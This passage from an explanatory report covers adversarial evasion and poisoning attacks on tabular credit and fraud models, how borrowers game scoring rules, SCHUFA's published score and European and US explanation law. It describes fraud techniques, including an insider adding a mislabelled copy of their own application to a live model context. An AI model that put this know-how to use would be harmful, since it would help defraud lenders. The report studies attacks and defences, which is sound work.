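A fraudster can also use a foundation model as the substitute in a transfer attack, which avoids having to train one. On the loans, attacks prepared on TabPFNv2 reduced XGBoost's catch rate from 67.9% to 32.7% and the random forest's from 64.6% to 30.8%. Attacks prepared on either tree model lowered the other's catch rate by less.

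The attacks transferred less reliably to other neural networks. STG hardly changed, but the share of defaulters caught fell from 70.2% to 50.2% for TabTransformer and from 68.1% to 24.7% for RLN. On the patient data, four of the five networks lost about 3 percentage points or less.

TabPFNv2 was a convenient substitute for attacking loan models, but VIME, an ordinary neural network, was a better one. Attacks prepared on VIME left XGBoost catching 10.2% of defaulters and the random forest 6.5%. The direct attack, which had access to the random forest's scores, left it catching 27.5%, so a direct attack doesn't always show how far a model's detection rate can fall.

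### The weights without the context

In one experiment, Djilani and colleagues tested an attacker who has the public weights but not the exact context. They prepared attacks on a foundation model with one context and sent them to the same model with another. The attacker's context was either a different sample of 10,000 rows from the same dataset or a random tenth of the target's own context. The last column of the table, taken from their other transfer tests, shows the result when the attacks were prepared on whichever other type of model made the best substitute. All figures are the percentage of positive cases that the target caught, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

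| Target | Unattacked | Exact context | Different sample | Tenth of the context | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 59.6 | 9.2 | 32.6 | 46.0 | 9.9 |
| TabICL, loans | 59.6 | 10.1 | 27.9 | 43.4 | 8.8 |
| TabPFNv2, patients | 70.5 | 30.8 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| TabICL, patients | 75.5 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 56.4 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 97.0 | 25.4 | not tested | 62.2 | 62.5 |
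| TabICL, phishing | 96.7 | 20.3 | not tested | 53.5 | 17.5 |

On the loans, an attacker with a different sample did 54% as much damage to TabPFNv2 as one with the exact context, and 64% as much to TabICL. On the patient data, it was 88% for TabPFNv2 and 78% for TabICL. Keeping the context secret gave more protection on the loans than on the patient data, though the TabPFNv2 result on loans varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 10 points). The attacker's sample and the model's context may also share some rows. If the researchers drew both at random, the overlap would be 1% or 2% for the loans but at least 10% for the patients.

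The attacker in this test still had data from the same source as the target. None of these experiments tested an attacker who has the weights but must build a context from another lender's loans, though an outsider is more likely to be in that position.

The last column suggests that the public weights matter less for loans. The attacks prepared on VIME did as much damage as an attack that used both the foundation model's weights and its context, although they used neither. VIME had apparently learned from the full training data, which is many times larger than a context of 10,000 loans. On the patient data, attacks prepared on the public weights with a different sample worked better than those prepared on any other type of model.

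The weights might also help an attacker more than the table suggests. MOEVA favours small changes, so many of its altered records probably lie just past the decision boundary, and a slightly different context could put them back on the original side. An attacker who moved records further past the boundary might do better, but Djilani and colleagues didn't test this.

Like a cipher key, and unlike trained weights, a context can be replaced in minutes. After a leak, the lender could load 10,000 other past loans without training anything. But the results for a different sample suggest that attacks prepared against the old context would keep more than half their effect.

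Returning scores weakens the protection further. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues tested an attacker who could see the model's probabilities but not its weights or context. They trained a small neural network on those probabilities as a substitute for the model. They also tried random changes with the same maximum size as the attack's, a control that Djilani and colleagues didn't include.

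On two sets of network-traffic records, the attack beat random changes by up to 38 and 54 percentage points against TabPFN-2.5, and by up to 39 and 52 against XGBoost. TabICL was so sensitive on one dataset that, with the largest changes, random noise fooled it almost as often as the attack did. Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change every field and didn't check whether the altered records described possible traffic, so the figures don't apply to loan applicants.

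### Replacing context rows with attacked ones

Djilani and colleagues also propose a defence called adversarial in-context learning. It applies the idea of adversarial training to the context and leaves the weights alone:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Use four parts as the context and attack rows in the fifth.
3. Put the attacked rows, with their true labels, in place of the originals.
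4. Repeat for the other parts, then divide the rows again and start another round, for up to 20 rounds.

Each new attack starts from the original row, so the changes don't build up. The defence used a perturbation budget of 0.3, and the test attack used 0.5. The table shows the percentage of positive cases caught under the full attack.

| Model and data | No defence | Attacked context | Retrained weights |
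|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0 | 41.2 | 12.0 |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2 | 39.6 | 20.4 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2 | 69.4 | 31.2 |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2 | 75.6 | 22.6 |
| TabPFNv2, patients | 30.8 | 51.5 | 31.1 |
| TabICL, patients | 30.5 | 54.7 | 32.2 |

Using attacked records as context protected the models far better than ordinary adversarial training of the weights, and it had little effect on accuracy for unaltered records. On the loans, TabPFNv2's overall accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.5%. The defended models also caught fewer cases under attack than without one, so the suspicious pattern in the first Lending Club experiment does not appear here.

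The gain depended on preparing the context with the full attack. When the researchers used only CAPGD, TabPFNv2 caught 14.7% of defaulters. TabTransformer did better after adversarial training, but that method had ruined two other specialised networks. A lender unwilling to take that risk might prefer the context defence, because it can undo that defence by restoring the original context.

### TabPFN and XGBoost under nine conditions

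Biloš and colleagues compared TabPFNv2 with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, first on clean data and then under eight kinds of damage. They trained a new XGBoost model on each damaged context. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Condition | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Random rows added | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| Labels of the most central rows flipped | 82.8 | 78.2 |
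| Mislabelled row added at the centre of a class | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| Labels near the decision boundary flipped | 84.3 | 81.9 |
| Values transformed by a cube function | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| Values transformed by a soft exponential | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| Values replaced by their ranks | 75.6 | 73.7 |
| Strong patterns in the data weakened, weak ones amplified | 79.6 | 75.8 |

None of these conditions is ordinary evasion. The four that add rows or flip labels are poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from. The three transformations distort whole columns. The researchers seem to have transformed the test rows as well, because XGBoost, whose trees depend only on the order of the values, gave the same result under the cube function. Biloš and colleagues describe the last condition inconsistently, in one place as a change to the test rows and in another as a change to both test and context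 rows. Even if it changed only the test rows, it would not be aimed at any particular decision.

TabPFN was more accurate than XGBoost in all eight conditions, but it started 2.6 points ahead and lost more accuracy in five of them. This comparison is useful to a bank worried about bad data. Djilani and colleagues attacked both models directly and found little difference between them, which is more relevant if the bank is worried about dishonest applicants.

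### Writing to the context

Someone who can add rows to the context doesn't need to know the weights or the rest of the context to change a prediction. Alparslan replaced one context row with an exact copy of the row to be classified, but with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, this reversed an average of 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. On the European card payments, one copy reversed 55% and 63%, though these figures come from fewer than 30 test rows per model.

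Ordinary models share this weakness. Adding a single copy to the training data reversed 99% of a random forest's correct predictions. The difference is when the copy can be added. If a lender's foundation model reads its context from a live database, an employee could enter a fictitious repaid loan that matches their own application, get approved, and delete the entry. With a fixed context, the employee would have to add the entry before the lender froze the context.

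An attacker who can add rows to the context can also learn what is already in it. Alparslan cites work by Wahdany and colleagues, who counted how many mislabelled copies of a row it took to reverse a prediction and inferred from that number whether the original row was already in the context.

In Alparslan's experiments, a simple check for duplicates of the new application found every copy but also flagged about 2% of ordinary rows. An attacker could avoid the check by entering a loan similar to their own instead of a copy, but Alparslan didn't test this.

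## How borrowers respond to secret and published rules

Most of the attackers so far have been programs that could test hundreds or thousands of records. An ordinary borrower makes one application, has only a rough idea of how the lender decides, and may have advice from friends. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how people in this position respond to a scoring rule. In their field experiment in Kenya, publishing an ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. But secrecy can also make a lender less accurate, because good borrowers who guess at a rule may guess wrong.

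### Paying people to look rich

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders grant small loans based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they gave it away instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. A survey supplied the facts the rules would try to predict, such as income.

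In some weeks, participants earned the same amount whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as high earners or as having another trait, such as a high score on an intelligence test. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only this offer, while the others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what different numbers of calls and texts would earn.

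The table shows the ordinary rule for income and how far weekly behaviour moved from its normal level.

| | Calls made | Texts sent | Texts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per action (US cents) | +0.625 | −0.395 | +0.065 |
| Change when the rule was secret | −4.7 | +12.5 | +17.4 |
| Change when the rule was published | +13.7 | −17.5 | −6.5 |

The formula rewarded people for making more calls and sending fewer texts. People who saw it did both, while those who had to guess made fewer calls and sent more texts. None of these changes is statistically significant, but the pattern holds across all the characteristics, with 75% of the estimated changes going in the rewarded direction when the rule was published and 39% when it was secret. The normal weeks used for comparison mostly came earlier in the study, so a general drift in phone use may explain some of the changes in the wrong direction.

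The amounts at stake were tiny. At the rates in the table, the average response to the published income rule added about 15 cents to a participant's payment. Someone who needs a loan has a much stronger reason to change their behavior.

### A rule that expects manipulation

An ordinary rule gives the most weight to whatever predicted best before anyone had a reason to change it. Björkegren and colleagues' alternative first estimates how people would respond to each possible set of weights, then chooses the weights that predict best after they have responded. It assumes that each further change to a feature costs more than the last, so a person stops when the next unit would cost as much as it earns. If a feature has weight β and a cost parameter c, the person moves it by

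x* − x = β / c

Suppose a lender scores people on texts sent and calls received, which are unrelated and both measured in standard deviations. On unaltered data, the best weights are 1.4 for texts and 1 for calls. Half the applicants never game the rule. For the other half, c is 0.5 for texts, which are easy to send, and 4 for calls, which depend on other people.

If the lender publishes these weights, the gamers send 2.8 more units of texts and arrange 0.25 more units of calls, which raises their scores by 1.4 × 2.8 + 1 × 0.25 = 4.17. The lender can subtract the average gain, 2.085, from everyone's score, but then the gamers score 2.085 too high and the honest applicants 2.085 too low. These errors remain because some people game and others don't; if everyone gamed equally, the subtraction would remove them.

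The next table compares three rules after publication. Errors are average squared errors, leaving out what neither feature can predict.

| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Error from lost information | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 4.35 | 4.35 |
| Ignores texts | 0 | 0.97 | 1.96 | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| Expects manipulation | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

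The third rule halves the weight on texts and barely changes the weight on calls. Halving a weight cuts the gain from gaming that feature by three quarters, because people move the feature half as far and each unit of movement gains them half as much. Ignoring texts would throw away useful information, as happened when Kireev and colleagues trained models without any of the fields an attacker could change.

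Björkegren and colleagues used the weeks when people were rewarded for a single behaviour to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. In the new income rule, the weight on outgoing texts shrank from −0.395 to −0.107, but the weight on outgoing calls shrank only from 0.625 to 0.542. The new rule also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were a little harder to change.

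A lender that can't run such an experiment could ask people to estimate the costs. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on these answers still did much better than the ordinary rule for income, but not for intelligence.

### What publication cost

The researchers compared each payment with what they would have paid had they known the person's true characteristic. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical difference between the two amounts, across all the characteristics.

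| Rule | Secret | Published | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Expects manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

The paper gives the second increase as 9.3%, because it compares the published new rule with the secret ordinary one. That is the relevant figure for a lender that now keeps an ordinary model secret and is considering both adopting the new rule and publishing it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, put the increase at about 8%. The 9.3% figure is considerably uncertain, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. In squared error, which the method is designed to minimise, the two increases are larger, at 51% and 19%.

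The new rule seems to have sacrificed no accuracy while it was secret, since its error was slightly lower than the ordinary rule's. A lender could therefore adopt it to protect itself in case the rule leaks.

Several features of the experiment limit what a lender can infer from the 23%. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same would have been almost as accurate, and for income alone the differences between the rules could have been due to chance. According to the paper's online appendix (2026), the researchers favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed, which tends to select rules that are easy to manipulate. But people gamed the ordinary rule much less than the researchers' model had predicted, and the error after publication was $4.64 rather than the predicted $7.78. With more money at stake, people might have come closer to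 the prediction.

The conditions also favoured secrecy. Each offer lasted a week, and working out a secret rule was worth at most $10. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who spent several months studying a real digital lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

### When good borrowers guess wrong

Secrecy can also mislead people whom the lender wants to approve. Strategic classification is a branch of machine-learning theory in which a bank chooses a rule knowing that applicants will change their records in response. It usually assumes that the applicants know the rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a bank that prepares for gaming but keeps its rule f secret, so that applicants respond to a guess, f̂. They define the price of opacity as

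err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the share of applicants the bank misclassifies when they respond to their guess of the rule, and the second is the share it misclassifies when they respond to the true rule. If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Secrecy can do a lot of harm even when applicants guess the rule closely. Suppose the bank judges applicants by one number, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those at 0 or above will repay and the rest won't. Anyone will raise their number by up to 2 to get approved, so the bank sets the bar at 2. If it publishes the bar, everyone who will repay can reach it and no one else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

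If the bar is secret and everyone guesses 1.9, good applicants between 0 and 1.9 raise their number to 1.9 and stop, just short of the true bar of 2. Those between 1.9 and 2 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The bank wrongly refuses both groups, which make up 48% of all applicants, although the true and guessed rules disagree on only 0.6% of unaltered records. A guess of 2.1 does much less harm. The only good applicants who fail are those between 0 and 0.1, who think the bar is out of reach, and they make up 4% of all applicants.

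In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation of this setting, each applicant learned the rule from a separate sample of past decisions. Secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 50 percentage points when the samples were tiny, and still by nearly 30 when they held 100 decisions or more. These applicants did only enough to reach what they thought was the cutoff. Cautious applicants would go a little further, as the thieves with substitute models did, so fewer would fall just short.

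Ghalme and colleagues also prove a condition under which secrecy must raise the bank's error rate. Secrecy changes the result only for applicants the bank would approve under a published rule and refuse under a secret one. Refusing the bad risks among them helps the bank, but their share of all applicants can't exceed the published rule's error rate, because approving each of them is an error. Secrecy must therefore hurt the bank whenever the share of applicants whose result it changes is more than twice that error rate. If the published rule's error rate is 5% and secrecy changes the result for 12% of applicants, at most 5% of all applicants are bad risks whom secrecy keeps out and at least 7% are good ones whom it turns away, so the bank's error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points. When secrecy mostly keeps out bad risks, the error rate falls and the bank gains by hiding the rule.

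They then tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online loan marketplace. The simulated applicants could change six features, including card utilisation, number of credit enquiries and loan size. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and fell to about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. However, software made all the changes, and the bank was trying to reproduce Prosper's own risk ratings, not to predict who would repay.

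Prosper's data also recorded social ties between members, so the researchers could simulate applicants who learn about the lending rule only from their acquaintances' results. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with an unaltered record. But the bank had refused nearly everyone this applicant knew, which made its rule seem much stricter than it was, so the applicant changed the record and lost the loan. When people learn this way, secrecy favours the well connected. People can also pool information deliberately, as when a German campaign collected volunteers' data to reverse-engineer the score of SCHUFA, the country's credit bureau.

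In the Kenyan study, by contrast, both rules were more accurate when secret. One likely reason is that the payments had no cut-off. A participant who sent a few texts too many lost a few cents, whereas an applicant who stops just below a cut-off, which most loans have, loses the whole loan. Ghalme and colleagues' bank had also raised its cut-off, expecting good applicants to raise their scores above it. In their example, a bank that hid its rule but left the cut-off at 0 would make no mistakes as long as nobody reacted. Their result is therefore a warning to lenders that combine secrecy with a stricter cut-off.

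### Renting a stranger's credit history

People in the United States gamed the FICO score, which many lenders there use, without working out its secret formula. They did this by becoming authorised users, who may spend on another person's credit card without being responsible for the debt. The score counted the account's history in the authorised user's favour, which helped people who shared a card with a spouse or parent.

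By 2007, websites were selling strangers authorised-user status on other people's credit accounts. *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, an American Banker article, describes how people with poor credit paid to join an account, usually without getting a card, and the account holder took a share of the fee. The article says that an authorised-user account could raise a score by as much as 400 points, on a scale from 300 to 850. FICO, the company behind the score, later reported simulations in which rented accounts rarely raised low scores into the 700s quickly. Both claims could be true if 400 points was an extreme case, though the sellers had reason to exaggerate the effect and FICO had reason to play it down.

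In June 2007 the company, then called Fair Isaac, announced that its next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007) put the number of people affected at more than 50 million. Some lenders then told the company that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required them to consider these accounts, especially when scoring married people, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*. About 35% of credit files listed at least one authorised user.

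In July 2008 Fair Isaac (2008) reversed its decision and announced that it would count the accounts, using a "patent-pending" technique to reduce the effect of tampering. The final version resembled the Kenyan rule more than the original plan did, because it kept a useful feature but made it less profitable to fake.

Secrecy had given little protection because buyers only needed to know that a long, clean account helps, not the model's weights. One website could sell that knowledge to thousands of people. The damage came from a cheap way to change a feature, as with the new email addresses that got past the fraud models for 20 cents.

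### Faking a feature and improving it

A lender should not want to prevent every response to its rule. The declined applicant from the scorecard has a card balance of $8,000 and a limit of $10,000. The applicant could reach the approval point of 0.467 by paying off $3,330, or by persuading the card company to raise the limit to $17,130 while still owing $8,000. Both give the same score, but only the first leaves the applicant with less debt. Even that may not help if the applicant borrowed the $3,330 from a relative and must repay it next month.

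This distinction affects how to measure the harm from publishing a rule, because approving people who pay off debt and then default less often isn't a mistake. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, changing a record never changes whether the person will repay, and in the Kenyan experiment, sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their model doesn't cover productive changes, such as "gaming" a test by studying. Both studies may therefore overstate the harm from publishing features that cause repayment, such as the amount of existing debt.

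If reliable borrowers can manipulate a feature more easily than unreliable ones, the manipulation itself helps to tell the two groups apart. Björkegren and colleagues' method can then give that feature more weight instead of less.

### Does the fear of gaming justify secrecy?

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision rules in only a narrow range of situations, even when institutions disclose a great deal. They ask how closely a feature is tied to what the institution wants to know, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions. A rented card account does badly on all three counts, while a record of repaying loans on time does well. Such a record is close to what a lender wants to know and takes years to build, and someone who builds one deliberately is probably a better risk. They conclude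 that the claim that disclosure generally leads to gaming is exaggerated, and that institutions can often find a form of disclosure that benefits society.

A lender can't reliably tell in advance which features are safe to publish. Almost any behaviour can change if the incentive is large enough, and a feature that predicts well isn't necessarily hard to manipulate. In the Kenyan data, the average battery level of a phone was among the best predictors and also among the easiest to manipulate. The people surveyed were also poor at guessing how hard each behaviour was to change. A feature's safety can change over time too. Authorised-user accounts were a reasonable sign of family support until websites began to sell them, and a lender that had checked them a few years earlier might have judged them safe to publish.

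This reply is a stronger argument for caution about particular features than for hiding a whole model. The Kenyan participants received the exact formula and a calculator, which is far more than a lender reveals by naming the main reasons for a refusal. The authorised-user trade developed around a score whose formula was secret, so a lender that relies on secrecy still has to watch for features that have become easy to fake.

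## SCHUFA and the law on explaining credit scores

For years, SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, defended the secrecy of its scoring formula. In March 2026 it replaced the formula with one that people can calculate themselves by adding up points for twelve published criteria. They can now look up what would raise their score, although many companies still use SCHUFA's older, secret scores. The change followed a series of rulings on what people may learn about automated credit decisions. The law requires much less explanation from a bank that blocks a card payment.

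### From a protected formula to published points

According to Jäger's *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026), SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, and about 11,000 companies can query it. A low score can keep someone from getting a loan, a phone contract or a flat.

A woman had trouble financing a car because SCHUFA had given the lender incorrect information, and she wanted to know how it had calculated her score. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that SCHUFA had to tell her which of her data it had stored and used. It could keep secret the weights in its formula and the groups of people it had compared her with.

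Campaigners then tried to work out the formula from its results. In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA project, run by the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, asked people to request their SCHUFA files and donate them. More than 2,000 did. Journalists who analysed the files found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held nothing negative about them. The journalists couldn't reconstruct the formula, however. Unlike an attacker who can choose each query, OpenSCHUFA had to use whatever its volunteers sent in, and the volunteers weren't a representative sample.

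SCHUFA released a score simulator in 2022, but Basic Thinking (2022) found it superficial. The official reason for keeping the formula secret was to prevent manipulation.

SCHUFA launched its new score on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. It had planned to launch the score in late 2025. Its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, postponed the launch until more companies had switched, the trade association BIIA reported. The old scores used around 100 criteria (Hesse 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*).

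### How the points add up

The new SCHUFA score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for each criterion. It works like the three-field scorecard in the first section, except that a higher total is better. The table gives the points for each criterion and a rough judgement of how a person could improve on it.

| Criterion | Points | Full points for | How to improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
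| Applications for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0–117 | None | Wait up to a year |
| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0–99 | None or one | Wait up to a year, though sellers decide when to enquire |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | None | Wait up to a year |
| Identity check | 0–38 | A reported check | Show a bank an identity card |
| Newest credit line | 0–36 | None, or older than two years | Wait up to two years |
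| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or at most three years left | Repay sooner |
| Instalment loan status | 0–19 | A loan repaid in full | Repay a loan |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | Having or guaranteeing one | Take on a large debt |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years | Wait |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years | Wait |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years | Wait |
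| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | Settle the debt, then wait three years |

The maximum points add up to 999 and the minimum points to 100. The first four criteria account for 320 of the 899 points that can vary, and most people could improve all four within a year. Another 244 points depend on the age of a card, a bank contract or an address, which increases only with time.

A person might have no defaults (264 points), a ten-year-old current account with an overdraft (49), no credit card (24), no credit line (36), no instalment loans (66, 61 and 9), no mortgage (0) and a reported identity check (38). They moved last month (0), and in the past year they have applied for two current accounts (44) and shops have made two enquiries about them (71). Their score is 662, which Expatica lists as "acceptable" (642 to 708). If they make no applications for a year and nobody enquires about them,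 they gain 73 points for current-account applications and 28 for shop enquiries. Their score rises to 763, in the "good" band, without counting the extra time at their address.

SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score for anyone with an open default, so good results on other criteria can't make up for one. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100 points for that criterion, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA says an enquiry from a debt collector also lowers the score for twelve months, but it doesn't give the number of points in its explanation of the criterion, so the published table isn't quite the whole formula for people with such an enquiry.

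### Can people game it?

Applicants don't fill in any of the twelve fields themselves. SCHUFA gets most of its data from banks, shops and phone companies. The score also ignores income, so the false income that fooled the Lending Club models would have no effect here. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), includes a complaint from a man who scored only 695 despite having more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts. The score's disregard of income may explain his result.

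People can still raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. SCHUFA counts several account or card applications within 28 days as one. If the person in the example had applied for both accounts in the same month, they would have scored 700 instead of 662 with the same accounts and finances. But this rule also helps people who are only comparing offers, and it would be odd to call comparing offers manipulation.

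Other attempts to raise the score would lower it. If the same person opened a first credit card to start earning points for its age, they would lose the 24 points SCHUFA gives for having no card, and a card less than six months old earns none. The application would also be their third in a year, which would take off another 44 points. Their score would fall from 662 to 594, in the lowest band. After a year the card would earn only 23 points, still one fewer than having no card.

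The authorised-user trade that troubled FICO would also be harder to copy, because SCHUFA ignores current accounts that a person uses but doesn't hold. The closest equivalent is the mortgage criterion, which gives 55 points to someone who guarantees another person's mortgage. But a guarantor may have to repay the loan, so a stranger would probably want far more for this than American cardholders charged for adding a name to an account.

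SCHUFA also reduced the weight of enquiries, from 40% in the existing bank score to about 20%. It attributes this to the growth of online shopping and comparison websites, not to a fear of gaming. The change still resembles the Kenyan rule designed to account for manipulation, which put less weight on behaviour that people could easily change.

SCHUFA once justified secrecy by the risk of manipulation, but its explanations of the new criteria don't mention that risk. It now advises people who want better scores to take out one large loan instead of several small ones, keep financial products for a long time, and make applications close together. Some of this advice could make the score a weaker predictor. If cautious and careless borrowers both keep an old card to raise their scores, the card's age becomes less useful for telling them apart.

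There don't seem to be any published cases of people gaming the new score. The nearest evidence is in the vzbv report on complaints that consumer advice centres received between March and May 2026. Some people said they felt forced to consider their score when deciding whether to switch providers or sign a contract. One complained of losing points for regularly changing to cheaper deals. vzbv warns that these striking cases can't show how common the problem is.

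It is also too early to expect much evidence. Several criteria take a year to change, and a survey reported in Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, found that most Germans have never looked up their score. A better test would compare people who had a given score before publication with people who had the same score afterwards. If more of the later group default, publication may have made the score less accurate, though a weaker economy could have the same effect.

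### What SCHUFA and its customers still keep secret

When SCHUFA last described the changeover, about a quarter of the companies that had used its industry scores had switched to the new score. It expected about half to have switched by the end of 2026 and has given the rest until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval. Until then, an applicant may calculate a score of 763 and still get a decision based on an older formula. For the older industry scores, SCHUFA lists types of data, such as past defaults and credit use, and explains that it assigns people to statistical groups.

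In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA also offers scores that consumers can't see. Hesse notes that one of them is a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA rejected the accusation that it lacked transparency, according to *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. SCHUFA describes its new score as completely transparent, which may be nearly right for that score but doesn't apply to everything it sells.

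A bank also has its own model. Jäger points out that banks check income and spending and may apply their own criteria. The SCHUFA score is then one input among several, and its publication doesn't reveal the bank's weights or cut-off, so an applicant who knows how to gain 38 points still doesn't know whether that will be enough.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people special rights when a decision about them is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA produces a score and a bank makes the decision, so it was unclear whether these rights applied to SCHUFA. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that they apply if the score plays a decisive part in whether someone gets a contract.

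The court said more about the explanation itself in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet, the credit bureau, had reached its result, and the bureau argued that its method was a trade secret.

The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula, which most people couldn't use, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. As the SAFE Finance Blog explains, the court suggested that a bureau could show how changing particular data would have changed the score.

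That suggestion protects the formula less than it might seem to, because such explanations can help someone copy a model. But the court didn't require a bureau to report the smallest change that would have led to approval. The declined applicant in the first section needed a utilisation of 0.467, but a lender could explain what would have happened at 0.3, which reveals much less about the cut-off.

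A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that case. A national law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. The German ruling of 2014, by contrast, protected SCHUFA's weights and comparison groups as a category. Most applicants will probably still never see a weight, but a company can no longer assume that its decision to withhold information will stand.

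German courts are still working out how much detail this requires. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside earlier judgments on SCHUFA's explanations and sent four cases back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The plaintiffs had complained that SCHUFA's method was opaque and its answers inadequate.

A new section of Germany's data protection act, § 37a, now sets rules specifically for credit scoring. Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that SCHUFA has had to disclose the main influences on a person's score since 20 November 2026. Publishing a points table doesn't automatically meet a duty to explain an individual result. According to the vzbv report, some people who asked why their score had changed received only general information, even though the criteria were already public. The federation also asks whether the new rules will cover every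 external credit score, which matters for scores consumers can't see.

### Resistance to attack under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail ("adversarial examples or model evasion"), poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality.

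The article doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy under attack, so a lender could meet it in different ways, which may include keeping the weights secret. But secrecy alone would be weak evidence of compliance if people can query the system freely, because the attacks in *FraudBench* worked well without the weights. Testing the model against attacks that change only mutable features and produce feasible records would be better evidence.

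These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Most systems already in use by the starting date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. It is debatable whether a simple table of points, such as SCHUFA's new score, counts as an AI system, so a bank's boosted-tree model may face stricter rules.

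The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category. Article 15 therefore requires resistance to evasion only from the credit models, even though criminals deliberately search for ways past fraud detectors. Banks must still protect their fraud systems under the EU's general rules on financial firms' IT security, but those rules don't address evasion attacks specifically.

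### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit bureau's score to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it, normally up to four.

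The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to find the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, and picks the largest shortfalls. Suppose those people have an average utilisation of 0.3, one enquiry and 60 months in their job. The declined applicant has a utilisation of 0.8, two enquiries and 20 months. With the scorecard's weights, the differences are

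- utilisation: 3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.5
- months in job: 0.02 × (60 − 20) = 0.8
- enquiries: 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5

The lender could name utilisation and length of employment as the main reasons. It wouldn't have to disclose the 1.5 or the weight of 3, or even say that utilisation was too high. An attacker would learn which fields matter most for this applicant, but not how far to change them, and wouldn't get the exact attributions that would reveal the weights.

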